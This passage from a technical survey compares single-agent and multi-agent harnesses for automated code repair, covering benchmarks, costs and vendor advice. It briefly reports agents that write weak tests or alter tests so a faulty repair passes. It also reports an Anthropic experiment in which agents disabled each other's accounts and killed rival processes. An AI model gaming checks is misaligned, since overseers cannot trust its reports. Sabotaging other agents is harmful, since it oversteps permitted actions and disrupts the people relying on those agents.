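To get this gain, a system must recognise the right repair without seeing the hidden tests. Zhang and colleagues' selector, DEIBase, does this with a language model and runs no tests. For each candidate, the model receives the bug report, the relevant parts of the code, and the code before and after the change. It explains, in order, what the problem is, why each piece of code matters, whether the change is in the right place, how it fixes the bug, and whether it conflicts with anything else, and then scores the candidate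 from 1 to 10. DEIBase collects ten scores for each candidate and submits the candidate with the highest average.

DEIBase solved 34.3% of the problems when selecting among repairs from four open-source systems, the best of which solved 27.3% alone. Together the four had solved 137 of the 300 problems (45.7%), so the selector missed many correct repairs among its candidates. It improved less on repeated runs of one system than on different systems. Adding more candidates helped at first, but the gain soon levelled off, and in some cases an extra candidate made the result slightly worse. The selector misjudges some repairs, so each additional wrong one is another it might choose.

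OpenHands's developers used this remedy with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They ran the agent several times per problem and trained a separate model, the critic, to choose among the results. The critic learned from records of earlier runs whose outcomes were known, and it estimates from a run's steps how likely the run is to succeed. *SOTA on SWE-Bench Verified with Inference-Time Scaling and Critic Model* (Wang, 2025) reports that the score rose from 60.6% with one attempt to 66.4% with five. These scores cover the whole benchmark, so unlike the Expert-Executor result, they reflect any problems the critic lost by choosing badly.

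Five attempts cost about five times as much as one, and the developers ran all five on every problem, including the 60.6% that needed no help. A supervisor whose advice worked would probably be cheaper, but we can't tell by how much without a figure for the cost of the Expert.

### When every attempt makes the same mistake

Independent attempts help only if they don't all make the same mistake. On the problem django-12193, five parallel runs of one agent all edited the same wrong file. When researchers restricted the agent to the correct location, it wrote the right repair. *PhoenixRepair* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to argue that agents explore too few repair strategies, and presents a system of the same name that forces them to explore more.

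PhoenixRepair first searches five times for the place to edit, and each search receives the places found so far so that it can propose a different one. If more than four distinct places remain, it adds two suggestions from an agent that traces the connections between files, such as which function calls which. A coding agent then writes one repair for each place. A selector ranks the repairs by how thoroughly the agent tested its own work and how many of the project's existing tests still pass. The better half goes on to another round, in which the coding agent gets written guidance based on the earlier attempts. This continues until one place is left, and the agent writes the final repair there with guidance from all its earlier attempts at that place.

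For instance, the coding agent's first repair in the correct place for a bug in the code checker Pylint stopped Pylint from searching inside folders it should ignore, but Pylint still reported the folders themselves. The agent received guidance about this omission and fixed it in the next attempt. This review came after a complete attempt, when there were test results to examine, whereas the Expert in Liu and colleagues' system gave most of its advice on plans.

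PhoenixRepair is built on SWE-agent and beat it with all five models tested:

| Model | SWE-agent | PhoenixRepair |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 61.2% | 66.0% |
| Qwen-Coder-Plus | 65.4% | 69.6% |
| GLM-4.7 | 65.6% | 69.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 69.4% | 74.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 72.2% | 76.0% |

Bjarnason and colleagues found that scores of identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points from lowest to highest, so any one of these gains could be partly luck, but gains in all five cases are much harder to explain that way. The evidence on what caused the gains is weaker. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the score fell from 74.4% to 72.2% when the researchers removed the search for several places, and to 71.4% when they removed the repeated rounds with guidance. Both drops are within the range of differences between identical runs.

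With DeepSeek-V3.2, PhoenixRepair cost $0.154 per problem, 1.85 times as much as SWE-agent at $0.083. For almost the same money, a user could run SWE-agent twice and let a selector choose between the results. Jiang, Wang and colleagues did not test this, so their results don't show whether planned variety works better than the variety that reruns produce anyway. The django-12193 case suggests that planned variety should work better on problems where the model is confident and wrong.

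### Loop detectors

The cheapest form of oversight is a loop detector in the harness, like the one in OpenHands, which is on by default and can halt a run. Besides identical actions with identical results, OpenHands lists four more signs that an agent is stuck:

- The same action leads to an error three times or more.
- The agent sends three or more messages in a row without making progress.
- Two different steps alternate for six cycles or more.
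- The conversation repeatedly exceeds the model's context limit.

A detector of this kind supplies no new ideas, so it can't repair anything by itself. It is useful because it ends a hopeless run early, which frees money for another attempt. It therefore works better alongside the method of several attempts than as a replacement for a supervisor.

OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, has a loop detector that recognises a repeated tool call even when the model has rearranged or reformatted the inputs, but it misses loops in which the inputs themselves change. A detector can also miss an exact loop that is longer than its rule covers. The agent in the hotel example adds a night, runs the tests, removes the night and runs the tests again, and a rule that looks for two alternating steps may miss this four-step cycle.

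## Repair teams with fixed roles compared with one agent

In a team modelled on a software company, each agent has a narrower job and a shorter context than a single agent would, and the agent that checks the code did not write it. But the agents have to pass on everything the others need to know.

### MAGIS, an early team

In *MAGIS* (2024), Tao, Zhou and colleagues describe a team in which GPT-4 plays every role:

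1. The Repository Custodian ranks the project's files by how well their words match the bug report. It then drops the files that the model judges irrelevant.
2. The Manager writes one task for each remaining file, and a role description for a Developer to carry it out.
3. The Manager and the Developers hold a kick-off meeting, in which they check that the tasks make sense and decide which ones must wait for others.
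4. Each Developer chooses the lines to replace in its file and writes new ones.
5. A QA (quality assurance) Engineer reads each change and either approves it or returns comments, until it is satisfied or the Developer runs out of attempts.

For the hotel bug, the Manager might give the billing file to one Developer and the refund file to another. Both need the same rule for counting nights, and the meeting is their main chance to agree on it. The QA Engineer reviews a change by reading it, without running tests, so it would have to think of the March guest on its own.

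MAGIS solved 13.94% of the problems in a quarter of SWE-bench, while GPT-4 on its own solved 1.74%. But GPT-4 on its own was not an agent, because it wrote each change in a single reply. Git, the tool that applies changes to code, could apply only 13.24% of GPT-4's changes, compared with 97.39% of MAGIS's. Among the changes Git could apply, 13.1% of GPT-4's and 14.3% of MAGIS's solved the problem. Most of the eightfold gain therefore came from writing changes that Git could apply, unless the GPT-4 changes it could apply happened to be for easier problems.

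MAGIS had a smaller advantage over a real single agent. On SWE-bench Lite, it solved 25.33% of the problems and SWE-agent solved 18.00%. However, MAGIS also received GitHub comments that developers had written before the human repair began, which SWE-bench normally withholds. Without them, MAGIS solved 16.67%, slightly less than SWE-agent. Adding the QA Engineer raised the score by 0.7 to 3.3 percentage points in every version that Tao and colleagues tested.

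### The argument for one agent

In *Don't Sleep on Single-agent Systems*, Graham Neubig argues against such teams from experience with OpenHands, the tool whose failures Liu and colleagues later studied. He describes GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Qwen-2.5 as recent models, so the post dates from late 2024 or soon after.

Neubig's example is CodeR, a team of five roles that share one model. A manager writes the plan, a reproducer writes a script that triggers the bug, a fault localizer finds the responsible files, an editor changes them, and a verifier decides whether the bug is gone. Neubig sees three difficulties with this kind of design:

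- The roles may not match the problem. CodeR's verifier can only answer yes or no. If it needs to search the code to be sure of its answer, it has no tool for that.
- Handovers lose context. If the fault localizer passes on only a summary, the editor may lack a detail that it needs.
- Each role has its own prompt, and sometimes its own code, and developers have to maintain them all.

Neubig's alternative is a single agent that can do all five jobs. General-purpose models are good at each of them, and developers can combine the roles' tools into one set. OpenHands lets its agent write code, run code and browse the web, which covers most of what specialised roles do. Instructions are harder to combine. OpenHands puts them all into one long prompt, which costs more and can distract the model. A harness could instead fetch only the instructions the agent currently needs, but Neubig knew of little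 research on doing this for agents.

The post contains no measurements, but others have made the argument more precise. Goldberg (2024) asked in *What makes multi-agent LLM systems multi-agent?* how a team differs from a single agent with several modes of operation. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) gives a procedure for turning any team that shares one model into a single conversation. At each role's turn, the harness appends that role's instructions to the conversation and calls the model again. The model still sees every earlier step, so no handover can lose information, and caching keeps the cost down.

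This procedure can divide the work as a team does, but it can't keep what one role knows from the others. In a single conversation, the tester has always read the programmer's reasoning, so it may test only what the programmer thought of.

Neubig accepts that teams are the right choice when one agent holds privileged information or when agents act for different people. In *SWE-Team-Bench* (2026), four or five agents act for different people, such as the code's owner and a reviewer, and each has private notes and can veto the change. This setup rules out a single agent, so the benchmark can measure how well a team copes but not whether it beats one agent.

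### Seven frameworks on the same model

*A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation of Agent Frameworks on Code-centric Software Engineering Tasks* (Yin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested seven agent frameworks, harnesses that other developers can download and adapt. Each framework had to build 1,200 small programs from short descriptions, find known vulnerabilities in 115 smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain), and repair the 300 bugs in SWE-bench Lite.

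Yin and colleagues class two of the seven frameworks as multi-agent. AgentOrchestra has a planning agent that directs up to three specialists, and OWL has a user agent that works with an assistant agent. All seven frameworks ran on DeepSeek-V3.1 with a limit of 100 steps, but each kept its own default set of tools.

An automatic script scores the program-building tasks from 0 to 1, partly by using a language model to compare texts. These scores are a weaker measure than hidden tests. The costs cover all three kinds of task.

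| Framework | Agents | Completeness | Executability | Consistency | Vulnerabilities found | Bugs repaired | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentOrchestra | Several | 0.86 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 44% | 3% | $370 |
| OWL | Several | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 57% | 10% | $25 |
| SE-Agent, first round | One | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 72% | 47% | $71 |
| Trae | One | 0.53 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 62% | 51% | $66 |
| GPTswarm | One | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 78% | 5% | $16 |
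| OpenHands | One | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 59% | 49% | $115 |
| SWE-agent | One | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 76% | 53% | $73 |

Yin and colleagues conclude that the teams wrote more complete programs, while the single agents did better on executability and marginally better on consistency. But the teams led in completeness only because of AgentOrchestra, since OWL scored below both SE-Agent and GPTswarm. AgentOrchestra's programs were also the least likely to run, and they cost $292 to build. OpenHands' programs cost $40 and practically always ran. The script multiplies the three scores into one, which is 0.36 for both teams and between 0.39 and 0.47 for the single agents.

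The teams' repair results look even worse, mostly because of a missing tool. SWE-bench accepts a repair only as a file that lists the changed lines in a fixed format, and AgentOrchestra, OWL and GPTswarm had no tool for producing one. GPTswarm, which is a single agent in this comparison, repaired only 5% of the bugs. The four frameworks with such a tool repaired between 47% and 53%.

A missing tool doesn't explain the vulnerability results, where the two teams came last. But the gap between the better team, OWL, and the weakest single agent, OpenHands, was much smaller than the differences among single agents. OpenHands found two percentage points more of the vulnerabilities than OWL, but 19 points fewer than GPTswarm.

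Yin and colleagues blame the teams' results on the planning agent, which has to process reports from all the specialists, and on agents that fail to notice each other's errors. In AgentOrchestra, the planning agent used about two thirds of the tokens on every kind of task. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it, as they could have by running AgentOrchestra without its specialists.

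SE-Agent is a single agent that works in rounds. After each round, a model summarises the earlier attempts, and the agent tries again using the summary. On the bug repairs, this raised the number solved from 142 to 159 and then 161. When SE-Agent built programs, its overall quality score fell from 0.46 to 0.22 and then 0.15, mainly because far fewer of the later programs ran. Further rounds can evidently make results worse as well as better, even with only one agent.

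### icat-agent: a tester who hides the tests

The strongest recent results for fixed roles come from icat-agent, which Chen, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) present in *Unlocking Model Potentials Through Adaptive Multi-Agent Scaffolding for Efficient Issue Resolution*. The system relies on keeping agents from seeing each other's work, which is impossible within a single conversation.

An agent that writes both the repair and its tests may write a weak test first and then a repair that satisfies only that test. In one SWE-agent run, the test covered only the example in the bug report, and the repair failed on other cases. Or the agent may write the repair first and then a test that confirms whatever the repair does. In a run on Django, the agent tested for the database command that its wrong repair produced, rather than checking the command's result.

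icat-agent separates the two jobs as follows:

1. A quality checker asks whether the bug report names the faulty file and function, describes the expected fix, and gives enough information to reproduce the bug. If anything is missing, an Explorer searches the code and writes a summary for the other agents.
2. The Validator writes tests, at least one of which must fail on the unrepaired code. At the same time, the Patch Editor writes a repair.
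3. The Validator runs the repair against its own tests and against relevant tests from the project. It tells the Patch Editor which kinds of failure remain and which statements may be responsible, but it never shows the tests.
4. The Patch Editor revises the repair. The Validator sees each new version, but not the reasoning behind it.
5. If the same failure keeps coming back, the Validator checks whether its own test is wrong.

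The last step remedies one kind of stuck run. In one case, after repeated failures, the Validator found that its test had overwritten a whole set of configuration values and so deleted a default. It corrected the test instead of rejecting more repairs. A single agent can correct its tests too, but it can also change them so that a faulty repair passes, as in the validation retreat that Liu and colleagues described. In icat-agent, the agent that writes the repair cannot edit the test.

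Chen, Ahmad and colleagues compared icat-agent with two single agents, SWE-agent and mini-SWE-agent, a lightweight agent that *SWE-Doctor* (2026) describes as a widely used research baseline. They also used Claude Code's developer kit to build a team with the same three roles, but with a lead agent that directed the others and collected their reports. They ran the comparisons on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of 731 problems in several programming languages.

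| Benchmark and model | System | Solved | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Verified, MiniMax M2.5** | mini-SWE-agent | 75.8% | $0.07 |
| | icat-agent | 79.4% | $0.08 |
| **Verified, GPT-5-mini** | mini-SWE-agent | 56.2% | $0.05 |
| | icat-agent | 64.6% | $0.07 |
| **Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5** | SWE-agent | 43.7% | not available |
| | icat-agent | 62.2% | $1.27 |
| **Pro, GPT-5.4** | mini-SWE-agent | 59.1% | not available |
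| | Claude Code team | 61.1% | $2.67 |
| | icat-agent | 67.4% | $1.49 |

icat-agent won every comparison, and three of its gains over single agents are larger than the differences of 2.2 to 6.0 points that Bjarnason and colleagues found between identical runs. The Claude Code team beat mini-SWE-agent by only 2 points. Having separate roles was therefore not enough to produce a large gain, and the isolation between the agents may have made the difference.

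Two Django bugs illustrate what the Validator can and cannot do. The first affected two related functions, and mini-SWE-agent repaired only one of them. The Validator wrote tests for the underlying condition and rejected partial repairs until the Patch Editor had fixed both. On the second bug, the Patch Editor found the correct one-line repair, which passed the Validator's tests, but then added an unrelated change that broke something the tests didn't cover. Mini-SWE-agent made the one-line change and solved the problem.

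The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the roles, because icat-agent also has better tools. These outline a file, trace which functions call which, reject edits with syntax errors, and pick out the project's tests that are relevant to a bug. Chen, Ahmad and colleagues did not test one agent working alone with these tools. Small changes to the harness can also matter as much as a team. With MiniMax M2.5, SWE-agent solved 72.2% of SWE-bench Verified in the PhoenixRepair experiments, and mini-SWE-agent solved 75.8% here. That 3.6-point difference between two single agents equals icat-agent's gain over mini-SWE-agent.

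On SWE-bench Verified, icat-agent cost roughly 15% to 40% more than the single agent, and that extra money would not pay for a second full attempt by the single agent. Icat-agent gained most on SWE-bench Pro, but the single agents' results there come from the public ranking and don't include costs, so the systems can't be compared at equal cost.

### ASAD: more agents only for hard bugs

icat-agent saves money by leaving out the Explorer when the bug report is clear. When its developers forced it to use the Explorer on 60 well-described problems from SWE-bench Pro, the cost rose from $1.05 to $1.30 per problem and the number solved stayed at 30. Majdoub, Ben Charrada and Touati (2026), in *ASAD*, take the same idea further and let the system choose the size of its team.

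A main agent receives the faulty code and automatic measurements of it, such as the number of failing tests, how deeply the code is nested, and how many functions depend on each other. It then classifies the bug as simple or complex. It repairs a simple bug in one pass. For a complex bug, it invents specialised roles and runs them one after another. Each specialist reports to the main agent, which can ask it to improve its work, up to a limit of three attempts. At the end, the main agent checks the code and can start again with a different plan, for at most five rounds.

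Majdoub and colleagues compared ASAD with versions that always use one agent, three specialists, or the maximum number of agents. All four ran on DeepSeek-V3. The table gives results for the easiest bugs in CodeFlaws, a set of small C programs from programming contests, and the hardest in Defects4J, a set of real bugs from Java projects.

| Version | Easy CodeFlaws bugs fixed | Tokens per bug | Hard Defects4J bugs fixed | Tokens per bug |
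|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always one agent | 76.5% | 1,100 | 16.3% | 2,000 |
| Always three specialists | 82.4% | 4,800 | 26.4% | 7,800 |
| Always the maximum | 84.6% | 6,600 | 25.8% | 9,100 |
| ASAD | 85.5% | 1,200 | 29.1% | 6,300 |

Adding agents beyond three brought no gain on the hard Defects4J bugs, and ASAD fixed more of them than either fixed-size team while using fewer tokens. On the hard bugs in a third benchmark, DebugBench, the maximum team fixed more than ASAD (73.4% against 71.3%) but used twice as many tokens.

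ASAD classified only 2.7% of the easy CodeFlaws bugs as complex, yet it fixed 9 percentage points more of the easy bugs overall than the one-agent version did, at almost the same cost. Most of that gain probably came from work that the main agent does alone, such as analysing the bug, checking the result and trying again. The one-agent version is thus a weak single agent, which makes a minimal attempt and uses about as many tokens as a few pages of text.

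On the hard Defects4J bugs, ASAD beat one agent by 12.8 points but used about three times as many tokens. Three attempts by the single agent would have used about as many, but Majdoub and colleagues did not test that. ASAD's agents also do not run their repairs against newly written tests during the repair process, a feature left for future work. A single agent that edits, tests and repeats would be a much stronger baseline. ASAD therefore gives good evidence that team size should vary by bug, but little evidence that hard bugs need a team.

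### The shrinking gap between harnesses

All these comparisons depend on the model as well as the design. Mehtiyev and Assunção measured a gap between harnesses of 19.4 percentage points with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 3.8 with Claude 4 Sonnet and only 0.9 with Claude Opus 4.5. Agents that shared a model also became more alike in which problems they solved, with the same outcome on 71% of the problems with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 93% with Claude Opus 4.5.

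Their data are also relevant to Neubig's worry about prompts. OpenHands's instructions are 5,602 characters long, and SWE-agent's are about 350. The longer prompt may explain part of OpenHands's large lead with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which needed more guidance than its successors, although the two harnesses differ in other ways.

The decline is less smooth than it looks from the three numbers. The first two compare OpenHands with SWE-agent, while the third compares OpenHands with Sonar, a different harness. Another harness, EPAM-AI, solved 76.8% with Claude 4 Sonnet, 10.2 points more than SWE-agent. Each score also comes from a single run. And the best systems now solve nearly every problem in SWE-bench Verified, so the gaps between systems on it have to shrink.

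On the harder SWE-bench Pro, icat-agent still led single agents by 8.3 and 18.5 points with models newer than Claude 4 Sonnet. On each benchmark, it gained more with the weaker model. On SWE-bench Verified, for example, it gained 8.4 points with GPT-5-mini and 3.6 with MiniMax M2.5. This fits the pattern that a harness mainly makes up for what a model cannot yet do alone, although on SWE-bench Pro the two models also had different baselines.

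Older results that favor either design need to be retested with current models before they can guide a choice. MAGIS beat GPT-4 largely because it turned the model's replies into changes that Git would accept, and current models rarely need that help. OpenHands and SWE-agent are both single agents, and most of OpenHands's large lead in 2024 disappeared with the next model. AgentOrchestra and OWL did poorly with a 2025 model, and a better one might lose less in handovers.

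Elaborate harnesses do not reliably help the newest models on harder work either. In *SWE-sweep* (2026), agents must find and fix many bugs in a project without being given bug reports. GPT-5.6 Sol fixed 2.9% of them in mini-SWE-agent and 1.6% in Codex, OpenAI's harness for its own models. Claude Opus 5 fixed 1.0% in mini-SWE-agent and 1.1% in Claude Code.

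## How Cognition and Anthropic changed their advice

Cognition and Anthropic, which both sell AI agents, have argued in public about how many agents a task needs. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, published *Don't Build Multi-Agents* in June 2025. The same month, Anthropic described a research system in which a lead agent and its subagents had easily beaten a single agent. By late 2026, Cognition was running several kinds of multi-agent system in Devin, and Anthropic was advising some of its customers to dismantle theirs.

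### Cognition's case against several agents

Walden Yan, Cognition's co-founder and chief product officer, wrote the June 2025 post. According to *Cognition / Devin*, a summary of the post, Yan argued that an agent taking over part of a task needs the full record of the work so far, because a short message describing that part leaves out the decisions that led to it. He also argued that every action contains unstated decisions, so agents working separately will decide differently without noticing.

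The post's example is a clone of Flappy Bird, a phone game in which the player steers a bird through gaps between pipes. A lead agent gives the background to one subagent and the bird to another. In My Weird Prompts' retelling, *Making Multi-Agent AI Actually Work*, one subagent builds a background in the style of Super Mario Bros., the other builds a bird that doesn't match it, and the lead has to reconcile the two.

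Giving both subagents the whole task also fails, though less visibly, as Floyd points out in *Your Multi-Agent System Is an Org Chart*. Both subagents now know that the game is Flappy Bird, but the request doesn't specify the drawing style, the size of everything on the screen or how the bird moves. One subagent might make the gaps between the pipes 120 pixels high, while the other draws a bird 60 pixels tall that rises 80 pixels with each tap. The bird then has only 60 pixels of room inside a gap, so a single tap sends it into a pipe and the game is unplayable, even though each part works when its subagent tests it.

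Even giving the subagents the lead's full record would not prevent this, because they make these choices at the same time, after that record ends. The lead could set the sizes in advance, but that would prevent only the conflicts it foresees.

Yan recommended a single agent that builds one part after another and can see all its earlier steps. When it draws the bird, it can look up the size of the gap. This is slower because nothing runs in parallel, and on a long task the history outgrows the context window. For that, Yan proposed compaction, in which a separate model reduces the history to its main events and decisions. Cognition had trained a smaller model for this, according to a line from the post quoted in the online discussion *evaluating the hype insights on multi agent system*.

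Kellogg (2025), in *The Case Against Multi-Agents*, replied that using a compression model already makes Yan's design a multi-agent system. That stretches the term, because the compression model doesn't choose any steps in the task. But compaction resembles a handover, because afterwards the agent knows its earlier work only from a summary, much as a subagent knows the lead agent's work, and it may repeat steps that the summary leaves out. Yan's design has fewer handovers than a team, but they still lose information.

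jxnl (2025), in *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems*, an account of a session with Yan, compares splitting a task among agents to the game of telephone, in which a message changes as people pass it on. Yan limited the verdict to its time, writing that in 2025 "running multiple agents in collaboration only results in fragile systems". Floyd takes the date as a sign that Yan expected the picture to change.

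Yan and Liu et al. discuss different failures. Working in one continuous conversation helps an agent make consistent decisions, but any wrong assumption also stays in the conversation and affects everything that follows. The Flappy Bird example gives no reason to think that a single agent will notice such a mistake.

### Anthropic's research system

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, published on June 13, 2025, describes the feature that lets Claude research a question on the web and in a user's documents. A lead agent plans the work and starts subagents, which search at the same time and filter what they find. ZenML's *building production multi agent research systems with claude* reports that a Claude Opus 4 lead with Claude Sonnet 4 subagents beat a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal research test. This is a relative gain, so if the single agent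 had scored 40, the team would have scored about 76.

The team also used nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent. In Anthropic's data, an agent typically used about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many. Token use explained 80% of the variation in performance, which suggests that much of the team's advantage came from reading more. A single agent can't simply read four times as much, because its context fills up, but it could make several attempts or save notes and start again. Anthropic's result doesn't show how the team would compare with such an agent if both used the same number of tokens.

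Research suits subagents because it consists mostly of reading. Two subagents that open the same web page waste some effort at worst, but two that edit the same function can break the program. Anthropic itself said that most coding tasks have fewer parts that can truly run in parallel than research does, so the two June posts conflicted less than their titles suggested. LangChain, a company that makes tools for building agents, compared the posts and concluded that reading is easier to parallelise than writing, according to Plushcap's *how and when to build multi agent systems*. In the Flappy Bird example, subagents could safely have looked up how the original game behaves, as long as one agent then built the clone.

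The developer Simon Willison, who often writes about language models, had doubted that running several prompts in parallel was worth the trouble, but he declared himself "sold" after reading about Anthropic's system (Willison, 2025).

Anthropic later gave more cautious advice. Its *Building multi-agent systems* says several agents use three to ten times as many tokens as one agent on equivalent tasks. It also mentions teams that spent months on elaborate multi-agent designs, then found that better prompts for a single agent worked just as well. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) advises teams that need several agents to start with the simplest arrangement that could work.

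### Cognition's partial reversal

In April 2026, ten months after the original post, Yan published *Multi-Agents: What's Actually Working*. Cognition's blog index summarizes it as "a narrower class works, where agents contribute intelligence while writes stay single-threaded". This is the single-writer rule, under which only one agent changes the code while others may read, search or review. The rule follows from the Flappy Bird example, because if one agent writes everything, advice from the others passes through an agent that knows its own earlier decisions.

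gu-log, a blog that summarises the post, lists three arrangements that Cognition uses.

Devin Review starts with an empty context, so it examines a pull request (a proposed change to a project's code) without having seen how the change was made. It reports bugs, and the writer fixes them. It finds an average of two bugs per pull request, 58% of them severe, according to ZenML's *multi agent systems in production code generation and review at scale*.

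A smaller, cheaper model does the work and consults a stronger one when it needs help. Unlike the supervisor that Liu and colleagues built, the stronger model can contribute knowledge that the smaller one lacks. But the smaller model must recognise when it needs help, and it has no reason to ask if it hasn't noticed a problem.

**One Devin manages others.** It splits a large task among them, follows their work and combines the results. ZenML reports that Cognition uses this for week-long tasks that produce several pull requests.

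The manager fits the single-writer rule least well. The managed Devins work in parallel, each in its own virtual machine (a simulated computer), so several agents write code at once. Separate machines prevent them from overwriting each other's files, but not from making incompatible decisions. The Flappy Bird subagents could have worked on separate machines and still produced a bird that didn't match its pipes. Each pull request can have a single writer, but the manager still has to find conflicts between pull requests. Cognition considers training models to communicate and delegate well an unsolved problem.

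### What a reviewer without the history can see

Withholding information from a reviewer can make sense even though Yan had argued that agents need the full record, because a reviewer has to question earlier decisions. An agent that continues the work needs to know those decisions to respect them.

After the hotel agent's first repair, its conversation contains the clerk's complaint about the January guest, a reason for the new formula and a passing test. If the developer asks the same agent whether it missed anything, everything in its context supports the answer "no". UT Austin's lecture slides *orchestration patterns* say that when a model reviews work in the conversation that produced it, "agreement is the easy continuation".

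A reviewer that gets only the changed lines hasn't read the explanation that made the formula look right, so it has to work out what the lines do. It might try an afternoon arrival and a morning departure, like the March guest's, and notice the missing night. The new context helps because the reviewer has approved nothing yet and has no effort to defend. According to the slides, it doesn't make the model any smarter.

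The reviewer's context is also short. By the end of a long run, the writer's context may contain hundreds of tool results and abandoned ideas. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* (2026) warns that such material slows responses and raises costs. A reviewer can use its whole context for the change and the surrounding code.

The missing history also causes errors. If the hotel had asked to bill by completed 24-hour periods, the March guest's bill for one night would be correct, and the reviewer would report a bug that isn't there. The writer has the request in its context, so it has to decide which comments to accept. If it accepts every comment, it may break good code, and if it relies too much on its own reasoning, it will dismiss useful comments. An empty context also removes only the assumptions that the writer picked up during the run, so two agents on the same model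 still share blind spots.

Willison (2026) is less impressed by specialist reviewers, writing in a guide to coding agents that the main agent is "perfectly capable" of reviewing its own output if it has tokens to spare. Willison thinks subagents are mainly useful for protecting the main agent's context. An experiment could test whether a separate reviewer does better by giving the same model the same review instructions at the end of the writer's conversation and in an empty one. Cognition's average of two bugs per pull request doesn't answer this question, because Cognition gives no figure for self-review and no count of false alarms. A developer can also get a fresh look from a single agent by starting a new session on the existing code, and researchers have measured gains from doing so on long runs.

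### Anthropic's tests of agents in groups

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) contains some of the most informative experiments from either company, partly because most of them went badly.

The successful one was a search for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. Anthropic gave 45 agents the same prompt, their own virtual machines and a shared forum. The agents reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent made the final decisions. With the model Claude Mythos Preview, this group found 266 vulnerabilities using 27 million tokens. Independent agents, each assigned to a particular part of the code, found 21 using 6.5 million tokens. The group therefore found about ten vulnerabilities per million tokens, compared with about three for the independent agents.

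Much of this difference arose because the independent agents were confined to the core folders, while about half of the group's findings lay outside them. Within those folders, Anthropic judged the two methods comparable per token. The two methods found largely different flaws, with only 12 in common, so running both was worthwhile. The task also suits groups unusually well, because an agent that misses one flaw doesn't spoil another agent's work.

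Writing one program together was much harder. Anthropic asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a text-based fantasy game for the web in 12 hours. Some prompts simply told the agents to form teams, some prescribed roles such as programmers and play testers, and some made one agent the chief executive. The prompts made little difference, and all the games were bad. The models did differ in how they worked:

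- **Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6** worked on the same files, and their changes often conflicted. Groups of 80 agents opened 876 and 980 pull requests respectively, but the agents merged few of them into the project and abandoned many.
- **Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview** merged most of their pull requests, but mainly because each agent stayed in its own files.
- **Sonnet 5** alone both shared files and merged most of its work.

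The older models' conflicts are what we would expect from Yan's argument. The agents on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts by following something close to a single-writer rule for each file, without being told to. That kept their changes compatible but did not produce a good game. Anthropic doesn't report having a single agent try the task, so we can't tell whether the groups did worse than one agent would have or the task was too hard for these models.

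Another experiment did compare groups with a single agent. Groups of four agents discussed a choice between two options, for instance in hiring or buying property, and then voted. The facts they all shared pointed to the wrong option, but each agent also held facts that the others lacked, and those together pointed to the right one. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents were right about 85% of the time, and groups of the other models between 17% and 36%. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Anthropic ran 400 rounds per model, so chance can't explain the gap.

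This experiment directly measures how much agents lose when they have to tell each other what they know. Yan claimed that a message omits what matters, and here agents failed to pass on decisive facts, or to persuade the others with them, even in a short discussion. However, the researchers split the facts so as to mislead the group. A lead agent on a coding task can give its subagents everything it knows, and the loss is probably smaller when the facts aren't arranged to mislead.

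Agents on the same model also tend to make the same choices. In an early run of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents that started at the same moment gave their branch (a separate line of work on the code) the same name, `mvp-game-loop`. This is a problem for reviewers and for independent attempts to fix a bug.

The worst behaviour appeared when agents had incompatible instructions. Anthropic asked three agents to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, and didn't tell them about each other. The agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled each other's accounts and wrote scripts that kept killing rival processes. Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in 98% of 120 runs, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. This conflict can't arise with a single agent, or with a team whose lead assigns compatible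 jobs. The result matters most for companies in which different people send agents into the same code.

### Folding subagents back into one agent

In September 2026, Anthropic released a blueprint for shopping assistants that uses one agent. *Anthropic“开源”电商Agent* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, contrasted this with Agent Teams, launched with Claude Opus 4.6, and dynamic workflows, launched with Opus 4.8, which both put more agents on a task. Anthropic used one agent here because the shopping cart, the budget, the customer's preferences and the state of the order all belong to one conversation. Splitting the job would mean passing this information between agents, which would use more tokens, take more time and lose detail.

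Anthropic's *Building agents* (Diane Sarkis, October 22, 2026) extends this advice to large companies. It criticises a design in which each department builds its own subagent and a central team adds a lead agent on top, so that the system copies the company's organisation chart. Handovers lose details and take time. Departments build overlapping subagents that nobody owns, and they add contradictory rules to a shared prompt. Each department also tests its own part, but nobody tests the whole system.

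Sarkis recommends one agent with skills, which are packages of instructions that the agent loads when it needs them. At the start, the agent sees only a short description of each skill. If a customer asks about a refund, the agent loads only the refund instructions. Tool search lets it load tools the same way. This addresses Neubig's worry that a single agent that takes over every role needs a long, distracting prompt. Anthropic's models also need less instruction than they used to, and the company has cut Claude Code's general instructions by more than 80% for its newer models.

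In Anthropic's comparisons at several companies, a single agent with skills frequently gave better results than a team of subagents or a single agent with one huge prompt, often at lower cost. One customer found that a single loop ran about twice as fast as its multi-agent system. The guide doesn't name the customers or give quality scores, so readers can't tell how large the gains were or how strong the rejected designs were.

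Merging agents can also break things. Cornelißen (2026), in *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab*, cites the guide's example of a customer support agent that became faster after the merger but began to answer a question about a delivery date itself when it should have checked with the shipping specialist. The old structure forced that lookup by sending the question to another agent, while the new one left it to the model's judgement. A rule in the harness could have made the lookup mandatory again.

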